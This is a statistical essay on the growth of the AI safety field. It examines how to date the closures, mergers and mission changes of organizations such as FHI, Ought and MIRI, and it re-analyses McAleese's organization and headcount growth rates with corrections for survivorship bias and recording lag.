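Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, so it can't show how much of the blame belongs to the faculty. Toby Ord, a senior researcher there, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that the institute's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The problems also started before the freeze. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that in 2019 staff listed risks to the institute itself, many of which suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring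 freeze.

### Choosing 2020, 2023 or 2024

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes FHI's closing statement, which mentions the 2020 freeze and the late 2023 decision. A compiler could therefore take any of three years from the statement as FHI's end date. The table below shows how each choice affects the number of technical organizations active at the end of the year, with all other dates taken from McAleese.

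| Year used for FHI's end | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 48 | 61 |
| 2023 | 16 | 25 | 39 | 48 | 61 |
| 2024 | 16 | 25 | 39 | 49 | 61 |

The choice of closing year for FHI has its largest effect in 2020, when the stock was small. The stock grew from 13 to 16 organizations that year (23%) if FHI was still open at the end of it, but only to 15 (15%) if FHI had closed. Using 2023 instead of 2024 as the closing year changes the figure for only one year, by 2%. All three choices give the same growth from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024.

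The best closing year for FHI is 2024, which McAleese also uses. After the freeze began, FHI started a research program on whether AI systems could be sentient and co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, so it was clearly still operating. The late 2023 decision could count as the announcement of its end, but people worked there until spring 2024. FHI has no date of legal dissolution because it was part of the university and never a separate legal entity.

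The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 but had lost much of its staff by 2022. Anyone counting people would need a figure for each year, because otherwise the whole loss would appear to happen in 2024.

Library records can also give the wrong date. Oxford's repository entry for the final report, Future of Humanity Institute (2024), lists a publication date of 1 January 2024 but a deposit date of 12 April, four days before the closure. The January date is almost certainly a placeholder.

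Many of FHI's successors were operating well before it closed. Besides GovAI, they include Owain Evans's Truthful AI and Aligned AI, a company that the researcher Stuart Armstrong co-founded. Evans also helped Katja Grace start the project that became AI Impacts. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute.

McAleese's tables include five organizations that FHI's staff or associates helped to start. FHI's closure removed one organization from the count in 2024, but those five remained.

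The last senior researchers mostly joined other institutions. Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, to work on AI governance. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new group at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and hoped it could become something like FHI for northern Europe. Neither move would appear in a count of AI safety organizations unless the compiler included the new employer.

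### Three other closures

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that helped people enter the field, announced an "indefinite pause" in July 2023. It offered career advice, health coaching and a newsletter, and acted as a fiscal sponsor for other projects. One supporter insisted that lack of money was the only reason. The person who ran the charity agreed that money was part of the reason but also described being burned out, and wasn't looking for new funding.

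The charity had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. A private donor could have paid for another year but hesitated, assuming the fund's silence meant it had concerns. A few days after the announcement, the head of AI Safety Support learned that the fund had also been short of money. If that account is right, both poor communication and a lack of funds contributed to the pause.

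AI Safety Support's legal entity remained open after the pause and continued to support several other projects. Its online discussion group for alignment researchers also survived and has its own entry on the AISafety.com map of March 2026. The head of the charity later started Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor. July 2023 is therefore a good date for the end of AI Safety Support's own programs, but not for the charity's dissolution.

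The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, and the immediate cause was a lack of money. In a post-mortem, a former employee considered three explanations: the center may not have been effective, funders may demand too much of advocacy groups, and funders' process for choosing grants may favor research.

The first explanation has some support. The center hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but the former employee said "we don't really know" whether its work had an impact.

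The former employee also argued that funders neglect advocacy, and guessed that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The estimate is rough because many grants are never made public. The center's tax status also made fundraising harder, because donations to it weren't tax-deductible and many foundations can't give to such groups. One large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did support the center.

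While writing the post-mortem, the former employee talked to people who knew the funding world and came to give the center's own mistakes more weight. This makes the account more credible, because a former employee has an interest in blaming the funders. The account still can't show whether a better-run center would have found the money. It would be reasonable to record the cause as "funding" and add a note about the management problems.

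The third closure is the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which operated at Oxford from 2018 until the end of July 2025. Ough's chapter, typeset in June 2025, describes GPI as having survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy, so its account of GPI's status was out of date within weeks. GPI's closing page gives no cause, and without evidence that the same bureaucracy ended both institutes, the cause should be left blank.

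GPI was only partly an AI safety organization. Its mission was to use philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. Of the roughly 170 publications on its closing page, 35 are under headings about AI, and about half of those are under headings that mention AI's risks. Four are about designing AI agents that people can shut down, which is clearly AI safety research. Most of the remaining publications cover other subjects, such as population ethics and decision theory.

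McAleese's tables don't include GPI, so its closure shouldn't reduce their count. A broader list could include it for all seven years and then record a closure in 2025. Recording only the closure would inflate the exit rate by leaving out the seven organization-years before it.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought studied how to use language models for careful reasoning. In September 2023, most of its staff left for Elicit, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). Ought also sold its intellectual property to Elicit.

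Three Ought directors with no financial interest in the company approved the sale after an independent valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit became profitable (Ought, 2023). Elicit announced that it had raised $9 million and that more than 200,000 researchers used its product every month.

People disagree about whether this was good for Ought's donors. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS compared it to OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, and wondered how donors felt about a company built on research they had funded. By early 2025, investors had valued Elicit at $100 million.

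A friend of Elicit's founders replied that the donors had probably done well. The friend estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and had received $8 million in cash from selling Elicit shares. Ought could now give that money to other projects, and had recently donated perhaps $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. The figures are approximate because they came from an AI-assisted reading of Ought's tax returns.

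If they are roughly right, the donors' money was not lost, but that doesn't fully answer the comparison with OpenAI. The donors paid for nonprofit research, and whether they got what they wanted depends on how much they value Elicit's product and Ought's later grants. The independent board and valuation are evidence that the sale was fair, though neither proves the price was right.

The move to Elicit, like GovAI's departure from Oxford, is neither a closure nor a founding. A compiler still has to decide whether Elicit does AI safety work. Its product helps scientists find and summarize papers, so a strict compiler could reasonably decide that the team left the field when it became a company. The stock of AI safety organizations would then fall by one in 2023, although nobody had lost a job.

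Ought is harder to classify. It had almost no activity after the sale, but if it now makes grants, it has become a small funder, and only a list that includes funders could show it as active again.

### Mergers and purchases

When one organization absorbs another, the number of organizations falls even if every researcher keeps working. The largest example in McAleese's tables is Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research divisions, in 2023. McAleese lists it as one organization active since 2010, which is sensible because DeepMind kept its name and leadership throughout.

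Companies that sell AI security products are especially likely to end by being acquired, because larger security firms want their technology. In August 2024 Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for security flaws. In September 2025 Check Point, an Israeli security company, announced that it would buy Lakera, a Swiss startup that protects language models from malicious prompts. McAleese's technical table, from the same month, lists Lakera as active with three FTEs.

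These sales aren't failures, and a buyer may give the team more money and staff. Treating DeepMind and Lakera consistently would mean counting Lakera as long as it remains a recognizable unit that does safety work. If its staff disperse among Check Point's other teams, its row should end in the year that happens. Outsiders may not be able to tell, in which case the best available date is when the sale was completed, which can be months after it was announced.

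### MIRI's change of mission

MIRI has never closed, but McAleese ends its technical row in 2024, with 10 FTEs, and starts a non-technical row for it that year, with 5. The AISafety.com map describes MIRI as the field's original technical research organization, now focused on policy and public outreach.

Each row makes sense within its own table. A count of groups doing technical research should exclude MIRI after it mostly stopped doing that research. When the tables are combined, however, MIRI, then 24 years old, appears as one of the 11 non-technical foundings of 2024 and one of that year's three closures. The two entries cancel out, so the total number of organizations is correct, but the 2024 counts of foundings and closures are each too high by one.

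A change of mission is also harder to date than a closure. An organization may announce a new strategy, hire policy staff for a year and let its technical projects finish gradually. The map still includes conceptual research among MIRI's categories, so MIRI may not have left technical work entirely. If staff lists from the time survive, a compiler could record the first year in which most of the staff worked on the new mission. Otherwise, the compiler could record the year of the announcement.

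### When the lists disagree

Besides FHI and MIRI, the only closure in McAleese's technical table is the Alignment Research Group at New York University, with dates of 2022 and 2024. The AISafety.com map of March 2026 describes the group in the present tense and does not indicate that it has closed. The map does the same for Ought, two and a half years after most of its staff left.

Some entries on the map indicate that a project is inactive. Two entries for blogs include the year of the last post, and a third lists the blog as "no longer active", so the missing notice for Ought is probably an oversight.

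| Organization | McAleese, September 2025 | AISafety.com map, March 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Alignment Research Group | Closed in 2024 | Listed as if active | Its leader, Sam Bowman, moved to Anthropic |
| Ought | Not listed | Listed as if active | Most staff moved to Elicit in September 2023 |
| AI Safety Support | Not listed | Listed as the home of a resource list | Paused in July 2023 |
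| MIRI | Closed and founded in 2024 | Listed with its new focus | The same organization throughout |
| Lakera | Active | Not listed | Sale announced in September 2025 |

The NYU group is the hardest case. A professor's group can continue after the professor leaves, while doctoral students finish their degrees, so McAleese and the map's editors may have looked at different signs of activity. Bowman's move is consistent with a closure but doesn't establish its date. The university's current staff page and the group's most recent papers would be better evidence than either list. Until somebody checks them, the group's status should be "unresolved", with 2024 as a possible closure year.

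Absence from a list is even weaker evidence that an organization has ended. FHI, GPI and the Center for AI Policy have all closed, and none is on the March 2026 map. But Lakera is also missing, probably for reasons unrelated to its sale.

### Five codes for endings

A column with only "open" and "closed" can't represent these cases. The five codes below separate the end of an organization from changes in its owner, legal form or mission.

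| Code | Meaning | Effect on the stock | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved | The organization stopped, and no successor took over its work as a whole | Subtract one | FHI, 2024 |
| Dormant | Nobody is doing its work, but it could resume | Subtract one until it resumes | AI Safety Support, 2023 |
| Merged | Another organization bought or absorbed it | Subtract one, unless it remains a distinct unit | Lakera, if Check Point absorbs its team |
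| Converted | Most of the team continued the work in a new legal entity | None | Ought to Elicit, 2023 |
| Redirected | The same organization changed its mission | None if the new work is AI safety; otherwise subtract one | MIRI, 2024 |

An organization counts as "dissolved" here when its work ends, because some organizations never had a legal entity and others keep a registered shell for years afterward. The main closure date should be the last day staff did the organization's work. An organization's lifetime then runs from the first day staff worked there to the last, which is also the fairest basis for an exit rate. The dates of the announcement and any legal dissolution can go in separate columns.

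A dormant organization that resumes within two years, the limit in Eurostat's rule, should keep its original founding year. After a longer gap, keeping that year is more doubtful, especially if different people restart the work under the old name. The compiler should then check whether any staff, money or projects carried over.

Some endings need two codes. Ought's project was converted when it moved to Elicit, while the remaining nonprofit was first dormant and may since have been redirected to making grants. The simplest solution is to give the project one row, continuing as Elicit, and to mention the old nonprofit in a note. A separate row for the nonprofit is justified only if it has staff again or regularly makes grants. Government institutes that only change their names need no code.

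The exit rate in McAleese's technical table depends heavily on the codes. Its three closures in 2024, divided by an average stock of 55 organizations, give a rate of 5.5%. If MIRI counts as redirected and stays in the total, the rate is 3.6%. If the NYU group also turns out to be open, only FHI's closure remains, and the rate is 1.8%.

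## From dates to a growth curve

Given each organization's start year, and its end year if it has closed, the number active in any year is the number founded so far minus the number closed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* does this calculation for 2010 to September 2025 and fits curves to the results. In it, McAleese reported 70 technical organizations, 67 of them active, growing in number by 24% a year, and 49 non-technical organizations, growing by about 30% a year. About 600 FTEs worked at the technical organizations and 500 at the non-technical ones, or 1,100 in all.

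Both tables are public, so anyone can check these figures. The totals are nearly right. The growth rates are harder to use because each is an average over very different years.

### Recounting the tables

The technical table has 69 rows, one fewer than the 70 organizations mentioned in the text, probably because of a correction. A reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate. The rows add up to 629 FTEs, which matches the text, but the total at the foot of the table is 645, probably also from before the correction. Excluding the three organizations with closure years leaves 66 organizations and 604 FTEs.

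The 45 rows of the non-technical table add up to 489 FTEs. The 500 in the text is a reasonable rounding, but the post doesn't explain the four missing organizations. Five active organizations appear in both tables, so adding the two stocks would count them twice. The staff figures seem to avoid this problem, since McAleese gave Epoch AI 5 technical FTEs and 20 non-technical ones.

The series below uses McAleese's dates without corrections. Stocks are for the end of each year, except in 2025. The last column counts each organization once.

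| Year | Technical foundings | Technical stock | Growth in technical stock | Non-technical foundings | Non-technical stock | Combined stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2011 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2012 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2013 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2014 | 1 | 5 | 25% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2016 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 8 | 16 |
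| 2017 | 1 | 11 | 10% | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| 2018 | 2 | 13 | 18% | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 0% | 3 | 17 | 28 |
| 2020 | 3 | 16 | 23% | 2 | 19 | 33 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 56% | 2 | 21 | 44 |
| 2022 | 14 | 39 | 56% | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| 2023 | 10 | 49 | 26% | 7 | 32 | 76 |
| 2024 | 15 | 61 | 24% | 11 | 43 | 99 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 66 | 8% | 2 | 45 | 106 |

### Technical growth before and after 2020

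The technical stock rose from 3 at the end of 2010 to 66 in 2025, a 22-fold increase over 15 years. The average growth rate, *g*, is the rate that would produce this increase if it applied every year:

3 × (1 + *g*)^15 = 66

This gives a *g* of about 23%, close to McAleese's 24%. But no long stretch of the series grew at that rate. From 2010 to 2020 the stock went from 3 to 16, which is about 18% a year, and from 2020 to 2025 it went from 16 to 66, about 33% a year. At the first rate the number of organizations doubles roughly every four years, and at the second it doubles in two and a half. (Allowing for the missing months of 2025 would raise the second rate to about 35%.)

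The average also depends on a small starting number. Leaving out DeepMind, whose safety team probably began later, lowers the 2010 stock from 3 organizations to 2 and raises the 15-year growth rate by three percentage points, to 26%.

The number of technical safety organizations has grown about 33% a year since 2020, so using the long-run average of 24% for recent years can lead to a wrong conclusion. One reader compared the 24% with an estimate of 30–40% a year for AI capabilities research and inferred that safety was growing more slowly. But the evidence for that estimate was mostly recent, including OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the 33% for safety organizations since 2020 falls within the same range. The 24% is therefore no evidence that safety fell behind, though the 33% doesn't show that it kept pace, because the number of organizations and the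 number of employees can grow at different rates.

### What a good fit can show

McAleese found that an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, fit the technical data best. The usual way to fit one is to take the logarithm of each year's stock, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line, and then find the line closest to the points. This gives 24.3% a year for the recomputed stock and 21.0% for technical FTEs. McAleese also reported 21% for technical FTEs, so this is probably the method behind both published rates. Fitting the curve to the stock itself, without logarithms, gives 27% because the large recent numbers have more influence on the fit.

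The line accounts for about 97% of the variation in the logarithms, even though growth in single years ranged from zero to 100%. Much of this smoothness comes from counting all the organizations open each year. An organization that began in 2016 and stayed open appears in ten consecutive totals, so each year's total consists mostly of organizations counted the year before. Almost any series built this way will climb steadily, and a flexible curve will pass close to it.

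Two straight lines fit the same numbers at least as well as an exponential curve. If one line runs from a stock of 3 in 2010 to 16 in 2020, and a steeper one runs from there to 66 in 2025, the typical error (the root mean square) is 2.4 organizations, compared with 3.1 for the best exponential curve. The two lines have an advantage, because they have more adjustable numbers and the year of the bend was chosen after looking at the data. But we can't tell from the quality of the fit whether the stock grew by a steady 24% a year or its growth changed suddenly around 2020.

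Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in outbreaks, where modelers often fit curves to the cumulative number of cases. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise, all with a known transmission rate, and estimated that rate from the data. When they used cumulative counts, ranges that should have contained the true rate 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time. The method treats each week's total as an independent measurement, but an error in one week carries over into all later totals.

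The estimates in that experiment were fairly accurate on average, but the measure of their precision was wrong. McAleese's 24% could likewise be a fair average for the listed organizations, but the points' close fit to the curve makes that figure look much more certain than it is. The number of active organizations isn't strictly cumulative, because some close, but with only three closures on record the difference hardly matters. King and colleagues recommend fitting models to the new cases in each period, which for organizations means foundings per year.

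### Straight lines and the 30% figure

For non-technical organizations, McAleese found that a straight line fit well and wrote that it described growth of about 30% a year. But a straight line doesn't grow by a constant percentage, because it adds the same number of organizations every year, which is a shrinking share of a growing total.

The line fitted to the 45 organizations in the table rises by about 2.8 organizations a year, which is growth of 33% in 2016 but only 8% in 2025. It gives a count of -5.5 organizations for 2010, so at best it describes the later years.

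The 30% figure more likely comes from the first and last points. Growth from 1 organization to 49 over 15 years averages 29.6% a year, and growth from 1 to 45 averages 28.9%. The single organization at the start is again DeepMind, counted here for its governance staff. From 2014, when the table has six non-technical organizations, growth averages only 20% a year, while technical growth over the same 11 years was 26%. Which half of the field grew faster therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2010 or 2014. Starting in 2014 is safer because one misdated organization would change the result less.

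In the combined technical and non-technical tables, the stock of organizations grew about 27% a year from 2010 to 2020 and about 26% a year afterward, so the acceleration in the technical series disappears. Non-technical organizations multiplied between 2014 and 2019, when few technical ones were starting, and technical organizations caught up in 2021 and 2022. The combined series supports steady exponential growth better than either series alone, but the earlier rate is very uncertain because the stock started at only three organizations.

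### How much yearly counts vary by chance

Few organizations are founded each year, so the yearly count can vary a lot by chance. If founders act independently and the underlying rate stays at ten a year, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 3.2 here. The count would fall between 5 and 16 in about 94% of years and outside that range in the other 6%, even with no change in the field.

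By this standard, the drop from 14 technical foundings in 2022 to 10 in 2023 and the rise to 15 in 2024 mean very little. If 25 foundings were divided at random between two equally likely years, the split would be 10 and 15 or more uneven about 42% of the time. The increase around 2021 is much too large to dismiss this way. The table has 11 technical foundings in the six years from 2015 to 2020 and 48 in the next four.

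It is much less clear whether foundings kept rising after that. The table below compares the recorded foundings with two simple patterns with the same total. In one, 12 organizations are founded every year. In the other, foundings grow 24% a year, as they would if the number of organizations were growing exponentially at McAleese's rate.

| Year | Recorded foundings | Constant rate | Growth of 24% a year |
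|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 2022 | 14 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 2023 | 10 | 12 | 13.0 |
| 2024 | 15 | 12 | 16.1 |

A chi-squared test measures the mismatch by squaring each gap between the recorded and expected numbers, dividing by the expected number and adding the results. The total is 2.2 for the constant rate and 2.0 for 24% growth. Chance alone would produce about 3 on average, so both patterns fit and four years of data can't distinguish them. But their forecasts differ widely. Starting from 66 organizations in 2025, twelve foundings a year with no closures would give 126 by 2030, while growth of 24% a year would give about 193.

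The number of foundings per year probably varies more than the Poisson distribution implies, because founders don't act independently. They apply to the same few funders and pass through the same training programs. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field should do more to encourage new organizations. In the discussion below the post, he credited the incubator Halcyon Futures with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce, both of which are among the 15 technical foundings of 2024. If one incubator or funder can add several organizations in a good year, a change of five from one year to the next is even weaker evidence of a trend.

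### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before the end of 2022, so 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 are convenient periods to compare. The table lists 23 technical organizations founded in the first period and 25 in the second. The annual growth rate of the technical stock fell from 56% to 25%, because about the same number of new organizations joined a larger total.

Two corrections would slightly reverse the comparison. METR's team was at work in 2022, a year before its listed founding. The table also dates ACS to 2023, but ACS is almost certainly the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which McAleese's own list from September 2022 already included with two researchers. Moving both to 2022 gives 25 technical foundings before ChatGPT's release and 23 after. With either set of dates, technical foundings jumped two years before the release and show no sign of a surge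 after it.

By contrast, foundings of non-technical organizations rose from 6 in 2021–2022 to 18 in 2023–2024, or 17 without MIRI, an existing organization that changed its mission. If each founding were equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least as uneven as 6 and 17 would happen about 3% of the time. This agrees with McAleese's description of faster non-technical growth from around 2023.

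Some of that increase came from governments. Without the British and American institutes and the EU AI Office, the split is 6 and 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. So the evidence that private policy and advocacy groups multiplied after ChatGPT is suggestive but not strong. An increase would be easy to explain, since public and political interest in AI gave such groups an audience they had lacked, while technical research depended less on public attention.

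Other measures grew much faster after the release. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, the number of AI safety papers grew from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 1.0% to 4.2%. McAleese found about 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, an increase of nearly 90% a year. Researchers choose that label themselves, so some of them may have only relabeled work they already did. Both series are still consistent with safety work spreading outside the listed organizations.

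### Turning organizations into headcount

To estimate how many people worked in the field in earlier years, McAleese had to guess how each organization grew. The 2025 model makes the simplest assumption, that every organization has always had its 2025 headcount. For example, it already counts 30 technical FTEs at DeepMind in 2010.

Someone who had been around in 2015 objected that the model's figure of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and named DeepMind as an example of the problem. In the table, DeepMind accounts for more than half of the model's 2015 total of 56.

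McAleese's earlier analysis, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), assumed that an organization's staff grew in a straight line from its founding to the present. The post describes this growth as starting from zero, although McAleese later remembered it as starting from one person. In 2025 McAleese suggested that growth from one person might be more realistic than a constant size.

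Applying both models to the 2025 technical table shows how much their results differ. In the gradual version below, each organization starts with one person and reaches its listed size in 2025, or in the year it closed.

| Year | FTEs with constant size | FTEs with steady growth from one person | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 |
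| 2021 | 264 | 104 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 197 |

The 2015 estimate is the reader's guess. McAleese collected the next three in 2022 from a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a Vox article and a presentation. The last is McAleese's own 2022 count of researchers at named organizations, leaving out 80 who worked elsewhere. The estimates use different definitions, and none is precise. But all of them are closer to the gradual model, although it is also too high for 2017 and 2020.

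The gradual model's estimate for 2022 is too low because some organizations hire quickly and then level off. The model assigns one person each to Conjecture and the Fund for Alignment Research in their first year, but the 2022 list has ten at each. A better model would have new organizations hire quickly for a year or two and then slow down, but fitting it would require staff numbers from several dates.

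The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the choice of model. If each organization's size is held constant, the technical workforce grows from 50 FTEs in 2010 to 604 in 2025, or 18% a year. If each organization instead grows steadily from one person, the workforce starts at about 9 FTEs and grows 32% a year. McAleese's 2022 analysis reported growth of 28% a year in researchers, and the 2025 one reported 21%. Assigning more staff to the early organizations is enough to produce a drop of that size, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that hiring slowed.

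Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 researchers in the old post to over 100 in the new one, and suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. McAleese replied that the list had grown and the model had changed. On the new list, the constant-size model gives 108 FTEs for 2016 and the gradual one gives 34, so the change of model can account for the whole increase.

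### Comparing the 2022 and 2025 lists

Comparing the two posts directly tests whether organizations stay the same size. Seventeen technical organizations appear on both lists and were still active in 2025. Their combined staff grew from 167 to 223, an increase of a third in three years. Changes at individual organizations varied widely. Apart Research went from 4 to 30 and Anthropic from 15 to 40, while CHAI's listed staff fell from 25 to 10, mostly because the 2025 figure was too low.

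The twelve non-technical organizations on the 2022 list more than doubled their staff, from 76 FTEs to 166. The constant-size assumption is therefore tolerable for established technical groups over a few years, but poor for non-technical groups over the same period and for both over a decade.

The headline totals rose from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, but much of this apparent growth comes from existing organizations that McAleese hadn't previously listed. The 2022 list included only 12 non-technical organizations, while the 2025 table includes 25 founded in or before 2022.

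The same problem made McAleese's 2022 forecast too low. McAleese estimated that the number of technical organizations was growing 14% a year and would double from 20 to 40 by 2029. According to the 2025 list, the number had already reached 39 by the end of 2022. The 14% rate also covers a longer period, starting in 2000, when MIRI was the only organization. The 2025 list gives 18% a year from 2000 to 2022, so part of the difference between 14% and 24% comes from measuring the 24% rate from 2010.

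McAleese also tested the old headcount model and found that its prediction for 2025, 484 technical FTEs, was about 20% below the new estimate of 604. That is a respectable result for a three-year forecast, but the comparison is imprecise because the two figures cover different groups of people. The old model counted 50 researchers under "Alignment Forum", an online forum that the post treated as an organization founded in 2018, and the new table has no row for it.

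The 2022 post estimated 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and marked the founding years for three professors' groups as rough guesses. The range runs from the sum of the organizations' lower bounds to the sum of their upper bounds, so it is too wide unless all the errors are in the same direction. The 2025 tables give only single numbers, so their totals wrongly look more certain than the older ones.

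### Other estimates

Few other estimates are independent of McAleese's. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 FTEs to 400. The new figure matches McAleese's total for 2022, but this adds little support because Hilton averaged three estimates to get it, and one of them was McAleese's.

Kidd's post puts the growth of "deployed research talent" at 1.25 times a year, almost the same as McAleese's 24% for technical organizations. Kidd had shared data with McAleese, so the two rates may be based on some of the same evidence. In the comments, Kidd also put the number of organizations promoting AI safety at about 150, compared with 108 in McAleese's tables. Kidd's examples include training programs such as BlueDot Impact, which McAleese left out, so a broader definition could explain much of the difference.

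80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, posted to the EA Forum in May 2026, gives the highest and vaguest estimate, that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. That is at least twice McAleese's 1,100. The organization had estimated 400 in early 2023, but its two estimates can't be used to measure growth, because the later one covers a wider set of problems than the earlier one, which counted only direct work on existential risk.

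Neither an updated version of McAleese's tables nor the formal report on the MATS census seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes the census as a snapshot taken just before a "flood of 2026 funding", so it could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of that funding. The census would be most useful if it included founding years and a list of the organizations, because without them nobody could tell how many of the additions since September 2025 were new and how many McAleese had missed.

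## How missing closures and late entries distort growth

Missing organizations distort McAleese's growth curve in opposite directions. Survivorship bias makes growth look faster than it was, because organizations that closed before McAleese made the tables are missing mostly from the early years. *Recording lag*, the delay between an organization's founding and its appearance on a list, makes growth look slower than it was, because organizations founded shortly before the tables came out are missing from the last year or two.

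### Growth in a list of survivors

Suppose foundings grow at a continuous rate *g*, so that the number in year *s* is proportional to e^(*gs*), and organizations of every age close at the same rate, *h*. In year *T* someone makes a list of the organizations that are still active. Of those founded in year *s*, a share e^(−*h*(*T*−*s*)) has survived, so the number on the list is proportional to

e^(*gs*) × e^(−*h*(*T*−*s*)) = e^(−*hT*) × e^((*g*+*h*)*s*)

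The factor e^(−*hT*) is the same for every founding year, because the whole list was compiled in year *T*. The other factor grows at *g* + *h*. A list of survivors therefore makes foundings appear to grow at *g* + *h* when they grew at *g*. If the same number of organizations began every year and 10% of surviving organizations closed each year, foundings on the list would seem to grow by about 10% a year.

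An organization active in year *t* has a chance of e^(−*h*(*T*−*t*)) of lasting until year *T*, so a stock reconstructed from survivors is also too low by that factor. Multiplying the reconstructed stock for each year by e^(*h*(*T*−*t*)) corrects this.

McAleese's growth rate of 24% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 21.5%, because the natural logarithm of 1.24 is 0.215. If *h* is 5%, the true continuous rate is 16.5%, or 18% a year. If *h* is 10%, the true continuous rate is 11.5%, or 12% a year. The table below also gives corrected growth rates for the periods before and after 2020.

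| Exit rate | 2010–2025, McAleese's fit | 2010–2020 | 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 22% | 16% | 30% |
| 5% | 18% | 12% | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 20% |

These corrections are slightly too large for the early years, because McAleese's technical table includes some organizations that have closed. Two of its three organizations from 2010, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), are listed with closure dates. But at every exit rate considered, growth is much faster after 2020 than before. A constant exit rate lowers growth in both periods by the same amount, so it can't explain the acceleration.

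Single cohorts can change much more. The technical table has 5 organizations from 2016 and 15 from 2024, all still active in 2025. At an exit rate of 10% a year, 41% of a cohort is left after nine years and 90% after one. That implies about 12 foundings in 2016 and 17 in 2024, so foundings would have risen by about 35% rather than threefold.

The result changes if young organizations close more often than old ones. With an exit rate of 20% for the first three years and 5% afterward, 41% of a cohort is again left after nine years. The estimate for 2016 is still 12 foundings, but the estimate for 2024 rises to 18 because more of that cohort has already closed.

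Leaving out closed organizations has a larger effect on the shape of the curve. Every cohort more than three years old lost 45% of its members in its early years, so comparing these cohorts exaggerates growth by only about 5% a year. Younger cohorts still include many organizations that will soon close. A list of survivors would therefore show a burst of foundings in its last three years even if nothing unusual had happened.

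This could explain some of the high count for 2024 in McAleese's table, but not the jump from 3 technical foundings in 2020 to 9 in 2021, because the organizations founded in both years were about four years old or more when McAleese made the list.

### Three closures in 277 organization-years

The size of the correction depends on the exit rate, which the technical table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggests is very low. Counting each organization from its founding year to 2025, or to its closure year, gives 277 organization-years. With three closures, the exit rate is 1.1% a year, which would lower McAleese's 24% growth rate only to about 23%.

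There are good reasons to doubt this rate. All three recorded closures are dated 2024. If closures were equally likely in every organization-year, the chance of all three falling in a single year would be less than 2%. One of the three, MIRI, changed its mission rather than closing.

The three organizations, MIRI, FHI and Sam Bowman's group at New York University, were all in McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, so the 2025 table has no closed organization that McAleese hadn't already listed. The most likely explanation is that the new search found only active organizations, and that McAleese knew about these closures because the groups were on the old list. Any organization that closed before September 2022, or that opened and closed between the two lists, had little chance of being included.

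The non-technical table can't be used to estimate an exit rate because it has no column for closures and omits the Center for AI Policy, which opened in 2023 and closed in 2025. The table's 45 rows add up to 208 organization-years. Adding the center would give one closure in 210 organization-years, or 0.5% a year, but that rate would mostly reflect how little anyone had looked for closures.

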